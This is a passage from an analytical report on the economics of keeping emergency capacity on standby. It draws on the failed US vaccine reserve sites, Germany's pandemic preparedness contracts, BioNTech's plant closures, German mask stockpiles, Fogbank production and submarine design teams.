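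Regular production also shows whether a plant works. Glennerster and colleagues recommend it as a check because some reserve capacity failed during COVID-19, including plants run by the American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, which had contamination problems. In their World Bank chapter, they propose ordering routine vaccines from different plants in rotation so that each plant stays up to date.

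This helps only if the ordinary work can stop in an emergency. During COVID-19, very few plants that made childhood vaccines switched to the pandemic vaccine, because their existing vaccines were too valuable to stop making. If ordinary orders tied up half of the hot reserve and halved its emergency benefit, its net benefit would be $60 million, less than that of the warm reserve. The hot reserve would have to keep at least 60 per cent of its emergency benefit to remain the better choice.

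A reserve that relies on ordinary sales to keep running also needs enough customers, and its owner may lose it in a market downturn. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* warns that weak demand threatens new local vaccine plants, which may have to charge more than established competitors to cover their start-up costs.

Extra shifts at a busy factory avoid some of these problems. *Emerging manufacturers engagements in the COVID −19 vaccine research, development and supply* reports that 37 manufacturers in developing countries supplied about 3.5 billion doses in 2018–19. In most cases, that matched what their filling lines could handle on one shift a day, Monday to Friday. Evening and weekend shifts could provide surge capacity on machines that already run every week. They would still need trained workers and enough vaccine to fill the vials, and the survey did not measure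 how much vaccine the firms could produce.

### Estimates for vaccine capacity

*Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month for two years and a manufacturer needs three months to install its production lines. If the manufacturer installs them during the clinical trials instead of waiting for approval, everyone gets the vaccine three months sooner, which is worth 3 × $1 trillion = $3 trillion. A more detailed model gave the same figure, so simple multiplication can come close when the whole vaccination campaign happens earlier.

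Multiplication works less well for valuing the size of a reserve. In the same example, doubling capacity cuts the vaccination campaign from 21 months to 10.5 but saves only another $3.5 trillion. Most of the harm has ended by the time the last people are vaccinated, so finishing earlier is worth less than starting earlier.

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) provides the detailed model. It assumes that the pandemic caused $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the estimated loss of output, to allow for damage to health and education. On that assumption, capacity for 3 billion courses a year (a course is a full set of doses for one person) was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Capacity for another billion courses a year was worth $989 billion if it came into use in April 2021, but $576 billion, about 42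 per cent less, if it came into use in July.

These values apply to a pandemic already under way. To compare them with a standby fee, a buyer has to multiply them by the chance of a pandemic and the chance that the capacity works. Glennerster and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 per cent. With a 0.8 chance of working, the extra capacity valued at $989 per course in April 2021 would be worth about $8 per course for each year on standby. Germany's standby contracts cost about 2.80 euros a year for a two-dose course. The benefit is larger than the fee, but it is spread across the whole world, while Germany pays the fee alone. The $8 figure also depends on a shortage like that of 2021. If the world already had capacity for 4 billion courses, the value per course would fall from $989 to $540.

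Manufacturers have little reason to build such reserves themselves. COVID-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40 per course, according to Castillo and colleagues. A fixed price does not reward speed, since a firm that sells a billion courses at $40 earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year. Athey and colleagues point out that delivering in a month requires twelve times the capacity. Both groups therefore advise governments to buy capacity instead of a set number of doses.

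Glennerster and colleagues give the fullest estimate of the value of capacity built before a pandemic. They took the relative frequency of small and large epidemics from records going back to 1600, and the current rate of outbreaks from the latest 20 years of data. They valued each death at $1.3 million and added lost output and lost schooling, which gave an expected loss from pandemics of $712 billion a year. They estimated the link between deaths and lost output from only five epidemics, but the deaths themselves account for 73 per cent of the total loss.

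Their proposed programme would install capacity for 24 billion courses a year. With further expansion during the pandemic, that would be enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months. The total is so large because much of the capacity would be set up for vaccines that turn out to fail. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would finish the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner than if governments started building only once a pandemic began, even if they then built as fast as they could. Compared with that late start, it would add $539 billion of benefits and $35 billion of costs in present value, a net gain of $504 billion.

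Because the benefits are about 15 times the costs, the conclusion holds even if the estimate of how often pandemics occur is far off. Halving the frequency reduces the gain to $293 billion, and doubling it raises the gain to $749 billion. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer before the programme's costs exceeded its benefits. The World Bank chapter by Glennerster and colleagues cites another forecast of at least one pandemic as severe as COVID-19 every 50 years, about twice the frequency in the main estimate.

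The assumptions about rent and reliability are more doubtful. The 24 billion courses would come on top of the capacity that routine vaccination needs, so it is unclear who would rent the plants. Without rent, the paper's cost formula implies about $100 billion of extra cost, which would reduce the gain to roughly $400 billion. The model allows for vaccines that fail but not for plants that fail to start. If the whole reserve had only a 20% chance of starting, the added benefit would be about $108 billion, still well above the added cost of $35 billion. With both problems, the added cost would rise to about $140 billion and the programme would lose money. The authors varied their assumptions one at a time, so their results do not cover this combination.

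The first part of a reserve is the most valuable. In the same model, spending $30 billion at the start yields a gain of $303 billion. The next $30 billion adds $201 billion, and a further $53 billion adds another $201 billion. A government that cannot afford the full programme can get most of the gain from half of it.

### The four readiness tests

Few capacities have estimates as detailed as these. It may be impossible to quantify the benefit per month for a team of specialists or an emergency legal power. The four readiness tests use the same reasoning but require only facts that an owner can usually find out.

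| Test | What it affects in the break-even rule | Answer that favours standby |
|---|---|---|
| What must the buyer pay for beforehand? | Set-up cost | A few items cause most of the delay, and they are affordable |
| How fast does the capacity decay? | Carrying cost and chance of working | It lasts for years, or a cheap exercise restores it |
| Does ordinary work keep it in practice? | Carrying cost and chance of working | People use the same skills and equipment every week and can drop that work in an emergency |
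| How long does activation take? | Months saved | Much less time than a late start |

The owner should pay in advance for the steps that would otherwise delay scale-up the most. Suppose a new facility needs equipment that takes 12 months to arrive, a licence that takes nine and staff training that takes six, and all three can proceed at once. Training the staff in advance saves no time, because the equipment still takes 12 months. Buying the equipment in advance saves three months, and getting the licence as well saves six in total. In vaccine manufacturing, Glennerster and colleagues note that technicians must learn by working in the particular plant and that regulators must approve each plant separately. Some of the slowest steps therefore cannot be completed without a plant.

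The rate of decay determines how often the owner needs to test the capacity. Suppose a team has a 0.9 chance of working just after an exercise and loses a fifth of its remaining chance each year without one. Its chance of working at the start of each year is 0.9 with yearly exercises, but averages about 0.66 with an exercise every four years. In the invented example, each 0.1 increase in that chance is worth $24 million a year, so yearly exercises would be worth up to $57 million a year more than four-yearly ones.

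Ordinary work can replace many of those exercises, but only if it resembles the emergency task. Staff at a plant that makes an mRNA flu vaccine practise most of what they would do in a pandemic, but filling vials gives staff no practice at making vaccines.

The owner should measure activation time in a full rehearsal where possible, because a contract or plan gives only the intended time. The measurement should run until the first useful output and include every step that others control, such as approvals and deliveries.

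## Vaccine plants and field hospitals paid to stand ready

One large vaccine standby programme failed when it was needed for COVID-19. The United States set it up in 2012 in response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, when manufacturers made an effective vaccine but the virus spread widely before most people could get a dose. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

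The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office of the US health department, signed contracts with three sites. One belonged to Emergent, a manufacturer in Baltimore, and another to the Texas A&M University System. The third was an influenza vaccine plant in Holly Springs, North Carolina, which Novartis then owned.

The contracts covered three services. In an influenza pandemic, the sites had to supply at least 50 million finished doses within four months. In ordinary times, they had to help other developers make drugs and vaccines for emergencies, for example by producing small batches for clinical trials. They also had to train workers. BARDA officials later said they mainly needed the help for developers, and described emergency production as something the sites could switch to. Between pandemics, a site could also work for commercial customers, as long as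 it released its emergency capacity when the government asked.

### Three sites with almost no work

From 2012 to 2021, BARDA spent about $400 million on construction, equipment and training at the three sites, and the sites added about $205 million. Emergent renovated its plant and roughly doubled its production capacity. Texas A&M built a new facility for vaccines grown in insect and mammalian cells. Holly Springs changed its process so it could make more pandemic influenza vaccine.

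This money was the premium. Officials from BARDA and one of the sites estimated the additional carrying cost at $30–60 million a year for each facility, or $90–180 million for all three. BARDA had almost no money for this. Before COVID-19 it placed six orders worth $33 million in all, an average of about $4 million a year, which covered between 2 and 4 per cent of the need.

Five of the six orders went to Emergent, mostly for small batches of experimental products such as Ebola and Zika vaccines. Texas A&M received the other, worth about $1 million, for work on an anthrax vaccine, and Holly Springs received none. Emergent's and Texas A&M's orders overlapped for only 18 months, from April 2016 to September 2017.

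In 2018, a joint team from BARDA and the Department of Defense reviewed the sites. Two were using none of their available capacity, and the third was using 7 per cent. The Department of Defense's own similar site in Florida was using about 38 per cent, which the reviewers still considered far too little.

BARDA distinguished between a site's capacity, meaning its buildings and equipment, and its capability, meaning the skills, materials and quality controls needed to use them reliably. The $400 million had paid mainly for capacity. Only regular production could build capability, because workers have to practise and refine a process, and engineers have to test the equipment repeatedly before regulators will accept what it makes. Without orders, the sites could not hire enough experienced people or finish that testing.

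The contracts also discouraged BARDA from declaring sites ready. Once it formally declared that a site could serve developers, it would owe the site a fee for staying ready, and it had no money for this. Officials told GAO that they therefore avoided making the declaration, although they knew that avoiding it hurt relations with the sites. BARDA tried to ask Congress for the money, but the health department's final budget requests for 2018 to 2020 did not include it. One site said the lack of funding had prevented it from fully staffing its facility.

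BARDA had expected other manufacturers to bring the sites regular work, but they stayed away, partly because a company that moved its product into one of the sites might have to leave in an emergency, when the government needed the space. BARDA officials pointed out that this risk exists at any plant, because the Defense Production Act lets the government require any company to fill government orders for medical supplies first. But customers could expect a plant reserved for emergencies to be among the first the government called on.

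The sites also had no record of making approved products. A developer who chose an inexperienced plant risked delays, and drugs and vaccines for rare emergencies earn too little to cover the cost of delays. The sites needed experience to attract customers but could only gain it by working for customers, a problem they could not solve by themselves.

BARDA officials also said that idle sites were difficult to assess, so their audits and visits to those sites were more limited. The government therefore had little evidence of whether the sites would work when needed. Officials at two sites said they had proposed projects, such as partnerships with developers, but could not agree on terms with BARDA. At one of these sites, BARDA's experts gave conflicting advice. BARDA's contracting officers also changed often, and the new ones did not know the contracts well.

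### What the reserved capacity produced

In 2020 and 2021, BARDA spent $506 million to reserve capacity at Emergent and $272 million at Texas A&M, more than 20 times what it had spent on orders in all previous years. The payments kept other work out of the plants. The sites agreed separately with vaccine developers on what they would make. Emergent's reserved capacity went to the active ingredient of one COVID-19 vaccine, and Texas A&M's went to two vaccine candidates. Officials at the sites could not say whether any of their output was used in vaccines that reached the public.

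BARDA now gave the sites the attention they had lacked. It held daily calls with both, helped them recruit, lent them staff with laboratory and manufacturing experience, and sent specialists to improve their quality controls. But before they could start production, the sites had to create quality systems that a plant in regular commercial use would already have had. BARDA officials said the sites were learning as they went.

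Emergent told the health department that cross-contamination had occurred at its plant, and stopped production from April to July 2021. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reported breaches of manufacturing rules that could have let one vaccine contaminate another. BARDA and Emergent tried to fix the problems, but in November 2021 they agreed to end the contract. At Texas A&M's main subcontractor, BARDA's auditors found inconsistent records and failures to follow risk assessment procedures. None of the sites reliably made vaccine on the scale the country needed.

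GAO attributes much of this failure to the years without work. Much of the evidence comes from officials at BARDA and the sites, who had reason to blame a lack of money rather than their own management. The 2018 review is stronger evidence because it identified the problem before the pandemic exposed it.

The record of orders complicates the explanation, however, because Emergent had received nearly all of the earlier work yet had the more serious failure. BARDA officials plausibly suggest that making small batches for trials does not necessarily prepare a plant for commercial production. If they are right, ordinary work has to match the emergency task in scale as well as in kind. Alternatively, Emergent's management may have been worse, and two sites are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

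Keeping the Emergent and Texas A&M sites ready might have cost no more than reserving them in a rush. At $30–60 million a year per site, eight years of upkeep would have cost between $480 million and $960 million in total. BARDA paid $779 million to reserve the same two sites after the pandemic had begun. With steady funding, the sites would have started with trained staff and working quality controls, though success would not have been guaranteed because they would still have had to switch to vaccines that nobody had made before.

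### The influenza plant at Holly Springs

Holly Springs had a regular commercial product, which the other two sites lacked. In 2009, before the standby programme existed, BARDA awarded Novartis about $487 million towards building the plant as an influenza vaccine factory. The company was to pay about 60 per cent of the total cost. In 2015 CSL, an Australian company, bought Novartis's influenza vaccine business, including the plant. Because people need a new influenza vaccine every year, the owner had a reason to keep staff and equipment working whether or not the government placed an order.

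That arrangement comes closest to passing the third readiness test, whether routine work keeps the capacity in practice. In an influenza pandemic, the staff would make a new version of a product they already knew. The owner had also risked far more of its own money than the three sites did under the later standby contracts, when together they paid only about a third of the cost.

A healthy business can also make a government contract less important to the owner. CSL and BARDA agreed to end the Holly Springs plant's role in the programme in 2018, and the plant took no part in the programme's response to COVID-19. Holly Springs is therefore good evidence that commercial sales can keep a plant running, but it does not show whether such a plant would deliver in an emergency. Its experience was also in making influenza vaccine, and that experience would have been less useful against a coronavirus.

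### BioMaP, the American successor

In 2022 the US health department announced that it was replacing the programme with the National Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Partnership, or BioMaP. Instead of 50 million doses in four months, BARDA now wanted enough vaccine for the whole American population within 130 days of identifying a possible pandemic threat, and enough for the world within 200 days.

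BioMaP was to be a consortium, a standing group of companies, universities and other organisations from which the government could order work. BARDA planned to use agreements exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules, because many drug companies avoid government contracts that require special accounting and audits. It hoped to attract large manufacturers whose commercial business would keep their workers in practice, so that BARDA would have to pay less to keep them ready.

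Some prospective participants were doubtful. Officials at one of the original sites told GAO that a consortium without regular orders would be more of an "on-paper" exercise. Officials at one site also expected manufacturers to remain wary of investing in plants that the government could take over in an emergency. Industry representatives said that companies could not afford to leave production lines empty for the government unless somebody paid for them.

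BARDA also had to manage a more complicated kind of agreement with too few people. In April 2022 it had half the contracting staff it needed, and that August only 13 of its roughly 80 contracting officers had authority to run such agreements. By February 2023, BioMaP had no dedicated funding, no formal budget and no date for starting production. BARDA officials hoped for a share of $10–13 billion in a wider White House plan for pandemic preparedness. GAO recommended that the new programme include a way to deal with these known risks, and the department agreed.

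The design addresses the lack of practice at the original sites, but someone must pay a busy manufacturer to keep capacity free or to stop profitable work. This funding was still missing in 2023, as it had been for the earlier programme.

### The German contracts, clause by clause

Germany signed its standby contracts in May 2022, after the American programme failed. Their terms differ from the American ones in several of the areas where that programme went wrong.

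The first clause sets the *qualification phase*, which the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts* describes as lasting up to two years. A company receives no standby fee during this phase, so it bears the risk of failing to qualify. Two of the five original contracts ended in this phase, before the government owed anything under them. The remaining contractors are BioNTech, IDT Biologika, and WACKER with its partner CordenPharma.

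The next step is a *readiness audit*. Each company writes a preparedness plan that covers its raw materials, production lines and staff. A centre at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the federal agency for vaccines, checks the plan, decides whether the company is ready, and monitors the company until the contract ends. The company needs the centre's approval to change the plan.

The *yearly fee* starts once the company has passed. The readiness phase lasts five years, and the two sides can extend it a year at a time to a maximum of eight. The government allowed up to 2.86 billion euros for the period to 2029 when it planned for five contracts. Five years at the 336.1 million euros budgeted for 2026 would come to about 1.68 billion euros, close to three fifths of that limit, as expected now that three of the five contracts remain.

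The fee buys Germany a *priority right*, which lets it claim the reserved capacity in a pandemic. The companies must carry out all the essential steps of production inside the country, which guards against foreign export bans on the finished vaccine but not on imported ingredients.

*Activation* begins with an order. The standby fee then stops, and the two sides negotiate a price for the doses. A government bargaining during a pandemic would be in a weak position, though having three suppliers gives it some protection.

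### What makes the German terms stronger

In both the United States and Germany, the government must pay a fee once officials find that a site is ready. The American officials had no budget for the fee, so they avoided making that finding. The German budget includes the fee, so officials there can declare a plant ready knowing that the government can pay.

| Term | American sites, 2012–2022 | German contracts, since 2022 |
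|---|---|---|
| Payment for building the plant | Government paid about two thirds in advance | Company pays, and earns a fee only after passing an audit |
| Payment for staying ready | Due after a declaration of readiness, but without a budget | Due after the audit, with 336.1 million euros planned for 2026 |
| Source of ordinary work | Other developers, few of whom came | The company's own business |
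| Promised output | At least 50 million doses within four months | Deliveries from the fourth month, with a first order of at least 40 million doses |
| Performance in a pandemic | Failed in 2020–21 | Not yet tested |

The German fee averages about 112 million euros a year for each contract, well above the $30–60 million a year that American officials thought a facility needed, partly because it also has to repay the company for building or adapting its plant. An average American site received about $134 million of public money for construction and training, and five years of proper upkeep would have brought the total to between $284 million and $434 million. Five years of an average German contract cost about 560 million euros. The plants differ in size and technology, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Germany is paying a realistic and perhaps generous price for readiness.

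Halle's even split between pandemic and commercial capacity may also ease the problem that drove customers away from the American sites. If the split holds in an emergency, commercial customers know in advance which production lines the government can claim, an assurance that customers at the American sites lacked.

Staffing is a weakness at the German centre that carries out the audits. In 2024 its eight permanent posts were vacant, and it relied almost entirely on temporary employees whose contracts would expire by the end of 2025. It risked losing knowledge, as the American programme did when its contracting officers kept changing. The auditors must also be able to judge a plant that may never have made the product in question at full scale.

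### BioNTech's plant closures

The German contracts rely on companies whose own business can shrink. ntv's *Biontech macht drei Standorte mit 1800 Mitarbeitern dicht* (2026) reported in September that BioNTech, which earned billions from its COVID-19 vaccine, now makes losses. The company is closing three sites with 1,800 employees after failing to find buyers. One of them, the Marburg plant, is likely to shut in early 2028, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Keine Käufer gefunden* (2026). That is more than a year before the five-year readiness phase at WACKER's plant in Halle ends.

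BioNTech had taken over CureVac, another German mRNA company, in 2025. CureVac held none of the three remaining standby contracts, so the takeover did not itself remove any reserved doses, but it reduced the government's influence. Germany exchanged its 13.3 per cent stake in CureVac for 0.6 per cent of BioNTech, according to the Bundesregierung's *Wirtschaftliches Potenzial der Biotechnologie und aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der BioNTech SE* (2026), a reply to questions from members of parliament. The smaller stake gives the government no right to a seat on the supervisory board and no say in business decisions beyond ordinary shareholder rights.

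The standby contract is therefore the German government's main means of securing BioNTech's capacity. In August 2026 the government said that it still had contracts with BioNTech and two other companies, and that it would have to examine the legal consequences if the closures left BioNTech unable to meet its obligations. It did not say whether the contract depends on Marburg or what penalty would apply.

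The three contracts cover 160 million doses a year of mRNA vaccine and 80 million of vector vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. BioNTech's contract is for mRNA vaccine, according to *BioNTech erhält Auftrag im Rahmen des Pandemiebereitschaftsvertrags*. WACKER and CordenPharma account for 80 million of the mRNA doses, which leaves 80 million for BioNTech, a third of the total across the three contracts.

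Together, the two mRNA contracts could provide two doses a year for 80 million people, almost the whole German population. Without BioNTech, the remaining contract would cover half as many. If only mRNA vaccines worked against a new disease, losing one company would leave half the country waiting for a second year of production or for imports.

A penalty for breach of contract could recover money, but it could not restore a plant whose staff had left. To protect the capacity, a contract could require long notice of a closure, or give the government the right to transfer the equipment and its operators to another company. Even these terms might not have helped at BioNTech, because nobody wanted to buy its sites. Someone would have had to pay the sites' full running costs, and the standby fee would probably have had to rise as commercial income disappeared.

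### The European reserve

EU FAB, the European Union's standby scheme, reserves capacity for 325 million doses a year across several vaccine technologies. The German government counts on it as a further source of supply. Its announced budget of 160 million euros a year would be about 0.49 euros per reserved dose, compared with about 1.40 euros in Germany.

The lower figure does not show that EU FAB is better value. The EU may be paying for existing plants that have other customers, which would leave it less construction to finance. It may also be accepting a slower start or a smaller guaranteed share of each plant. Comparing value requires knowing the activation time and the chance that the capacity will work when called on, as well as the price of a reserved dose.

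No pandemic has yet tested the German contracts or EU FAB. The audits show that officials examined the plants and their plans, and that some companies left before they qualified. But the American sites also had contracts, buildings and government supervision, and their worst faults appeared only when they tried to produce at full scale. A European government could get stronger evidence by ordering a large batch of an ordinary vaccine from a reserved line and having regulators assess it as if it were for sale.

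### Stored masks and mobile hospitals

Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, has not yet published an assessment of whether the vaccine contracts are worth their cost. Its 2025 budget report only lists the planned spending. The office has published detailed criticism of another pandemic reserve, the government's stock of protective masks.

The German health ministry bought 5.8 billion masks for 5.9 billion euros, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Aufarbeitung der Corona-Pandemie und Lehren für zukünftige pandemische Ereignisse* (2025). Only 1.7 billion of them reached users in Germany. The ministry has destroyed or plans to destroy more than half of the total. Storage, transport, destruction and outside advice had cost another 517 million euros by the end of 2024, and the ministry expects to spend more than 110 million over the following three years.

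The ministry had bought the masks for immediate use and only later described the surplus as the core of a national health reserve. It still denies that it bought too many. The auditors reply that in April 2020 the ministry itself estimated that it needed 275 million imported masks, with German factories supplying later needs. The case is little evidence of how well a planned reserve would work, but it does show that stored goods can expire before anyone uses them. Large quantities of the masks passed their expiry date, and from 2023 the ministry managed to give away only 55 million.

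The masks were also slow to deliver, even though they were already in a warehouse. About three months usually passed between a decision to supply a group, such as care homes, and the arrival of the masks. That is only a little faster than a factory under one of the German vaccine contracts, which has to begin deliveries in the fourth month after an order. Storing equipment saves manufacturing time, but someone still has to know who needs it, pick out the usable stock and arrange transport.

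The Bundesrechnungshof recommends keeping reserves at large hospitals and wholesalers rather than in a central federal stockpile, because hospitals and wholesalers know what they need and can use the oldest stock in their normal work while they buy replacements. Routine work kept Holly Springs in practice in the same way. Rotating stock works for masks because hospitals use them every day, and the extra cost is mainly the space and the money tied up in a larger stock.

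Mobile hospitals are harder to renew in this way because most have no everyday use. California bought several in 2006 to prepare for disasters but cut the money for their upkeep in 2011, and it no longer had them ready when COVID-19 arrived. Tents and beds can be stored for years at little cost, but medical devices need maintenance, batteries and drugs expire, and a hospital also needs doctors and nurses who can leave their usual jobs.

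By cutting the upkeep, California gave up most of the value of its earlier purchase. Contracts that fix the upkeep for several years, as Germany's do, make such cuts harder while they run. The first of Germany's five-year terms will end before the decade does, and the government will then have to decide whether to keep paying for plants it may never have used.

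## Keeping expert teams in reserve

A mobile hospital can be kept in reserve for years by storing it in a warehouse, but this does not work for its doctors. When the capacity consists of people, a standby payment has to preserve several things at once, and each can be lost in a different way.

| What the payment preserves | Usual cause of loss | What keeps it alive |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | People stop practising | Real work, or exercises that closely resemble it |
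| Unwritten know-how | Experienced people retire before they have taught anyone | Older and younger staff working on the same project |
| Working relationships | Moves, reorganisations and new owners split the team | Regular joint work |
| Security clearances and contracts | They expire, or lapse when someone changes jobs | Renewal in quiet years |

Clearances and contracts are the cheapest of these to maintain, but missing ones can delay everything else. Even a highly skilled expert cannot start work at a secret site without a clearance.

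### Whether know-how can be lost

Unwritten know-how is also called tacit knowledge. The researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it cannot be passed on through documents or computer files.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the last designers had no successors to teach, the weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard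 part. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that the new laboratory at Los Alamos was not worth joining because a bomb would be so simple to design. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering whose difficulty the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their claim by saying that a later generation would have to reinvent parts of the weapon but would know from the start that it could be built. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, but the same erosion is a disadvantage for the owner of a reserve.

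The United States has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The plants that made Fogbank in the 1980s closed in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began refurbishing the warhead in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

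The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other warheads. After it resumed, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material, the kind of detail that experienced workers may know but written records may omit. The NNSA had also dropped the substitute early, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

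In March 2007, the NNSA found problems in the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million and developing a substitute took $23 million. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby and maintained the skills of its technicians, who had no refurbished warheads to assemble for a year because one process was missing.

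In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said these were normal difficulties in starting to make a complex material, though it agreed that retirements had made them worse. It added that it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. A Los Alamos journal quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reported that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The case therefore supports the qualified version of the uninvention argument, because the know-how disappeared but was recovered with time and money. Poor management also accounted for some of the $69 million, since GAO concluded that the NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan.

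### How quickly unused skills fade

People who stay on a team also lose skills they don't practise. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications on what happens to trained skills without practice. The loss was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores in a group) after more than a year without practice. If scores follow the normal bell curve, the average person then performed worse than about 92 per cent of the group had at the end of training.

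Performance declined less on physical and speed-based tasks than on mental and accuracy-based ones, which is discouraging for a reserve of analysts or engineers. But the studies tested what people retained from a course of training, so the average may overstate the loss for someone with 20 years of experience.

A refresher course can restore a procedure that someone once knew well, such as starting a generator or filling in an emergency request. It is a weaker substitute for work that depends on judgement about new problems. Even closely related work may not maintain that judgement. Engineers who support submarines already in service use similar skills and the same kind of design software as colleagues who work on new classes. Yet both American shipyards that design nuclear submarines told RAND, a research organisation, that these engineers begin to lose their proficiency at new design after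 about a year. This was the shipyards' opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the experience of the American vaccine plants, where small trial batches seem to have left staff unready for full-scale production.

### What it costs to keep submarine designers

In the mid-2000s, the US Navy faced its first period since the arrival of nuclear power without a new submarine to design. It asked RAND whether it should pay designers to stay. The resulting study, summarised in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), assumed that the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years and about 35 million hours of work.

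The study compared three options. The shipyards could let their design staff shrink to match the work already on order, then rehire when the new project began. They could keep extra designers on staff until the project began. Or the Navy could start the new design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, which would give the existing staff real work almost at once. RAND estimated the cost of each option separately for Electric Boat and Newport News, assuming that one yard would do the whole design.

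| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if staff shrink and the yard rehires | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cost if staff shrink and the yard rehires | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost of the gap and the new design with that core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
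| Total cost of an early start and a 20-year design | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

At Electric Boat, spending an extra $600 million on keeping design staff would cut the cost of the later design by about $1 billion. At Newport News, an extra $900 million would save about $3 billion. Rebuilding a team is expensive because the yard pays for recruitment and severance, hurried training costs more than gradual training, and newcomers work slowly, which delays the whole project. However, keeping more than about 1,400 people at Electric Boat would cost more than letting the team shrink.

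The best size for the core hardly depended on when the next design would begin. At Electric Boat, it stayed between 750 and 850 people for start dates from 2009 to 2018. But each extra year of waiting would add about $100 million to the cost there and about $150 million at Newport News. A sponsor can therefore decide how many people to keep before it knows how long it will have to pay them.

These savings depend on several assumptions. The two shipyards supplied the figures on hiring and productivity, and stood to benefit from a decision to pay their staff. RAND also assumed that engineers who support existing submarines could not act as mentors on a new design, which makes rebuilding look harder. But it made rebuilding look easier by assuming that a yard could rebuild from any level, however low, and by ignoring the chance that good engineers would avoid an unstable industry. Finally, RAND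 assumed that each 1 per cent of delay would add 1 per cent to the cost. That matched the Virginia class of submarines, where schedule and cost both overran by 12 per cent, but on the earlier Seawolf class a 107 per cent delay came with a 212 per cent rise in cost.

The retained designers would also need useful work. RAND considered updates to the Virginia class, designs that nobody would build, work on other ships, and projects with allies. It doubted that all of these together would preserve skills as well as designing a new submarine would. This made the 20-year design look attractive, although RAND warned that the submarine might be partly obsolete by the time it went to sea. Unlike keeping a reserve, starting early commits the Navy to the project, so it suits a buyer who is sure of needing the submarine and unsure only about the date.

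A core team needs the right people as well as enough of them. About 10 per cent of the technical skills took ten years of experience to develop, and some, such as making a submarine quiet, had little or no use outside the industry. About half of the planning and production engineers at Newport News were over 50. The experts with these skills are the people to keep first, together with younger staff who can learn from them, because a yard can hire ordinary draughtsmen or electrical engineers later.

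The Navy also needed its own experts to judge whether the shipyards' work was safe. Schank and colleagues estimated that sustaining them at the Navy's Carderock research centre would cost $30–35 million a year.

### What the British gap cost

Britain had already let its submarine teams run down when it signed the contract for the Astute class in 1997. Almost 20 years had passed since designers worked on the previous class, the Vanguard, and employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. By 2009, the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over its original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late, according to a 2011 study by RAND.

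The loss went beyond individual skills. Many suppliers had left the industry, so parts that the designers had planned to reuse no longer existed. The Ministry of Defence had cut its team at the shipyard from 50 people to four and could not see how far the work was falling behind. The company in charge had never designed a submarine, and its design team was in Farnborough, far from the Barrow engineers who remembered the Vanguard. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, and many experienced managers left.

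Britain recovered partly by borrowing a team that the United States had kept in work. From 2003, about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat helped produce the drawings, a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure link. One of the company's employees eventually became director of the Astute project.

Nobody can say how much of the overrun came from the gap, because other problems also raised costs. New design software proved much harder to use than expected, inflation exceeded the forecasts, and the contract rewarded the yard for installing pipes and cables before the design was finished, so workers later had to rip some of them out. RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, written for the Ministry of Defence in 2005, estimated that a core of about 200 people could preserve British design expertise for perhaps £15 million a year. Over twenty years,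 that would cost £300 million. On a rough comparison that ignores changes in prices and any benefit from earlier delivery, the core would have paid for itself if it had prevented more than about 22 per cent of the overrun.

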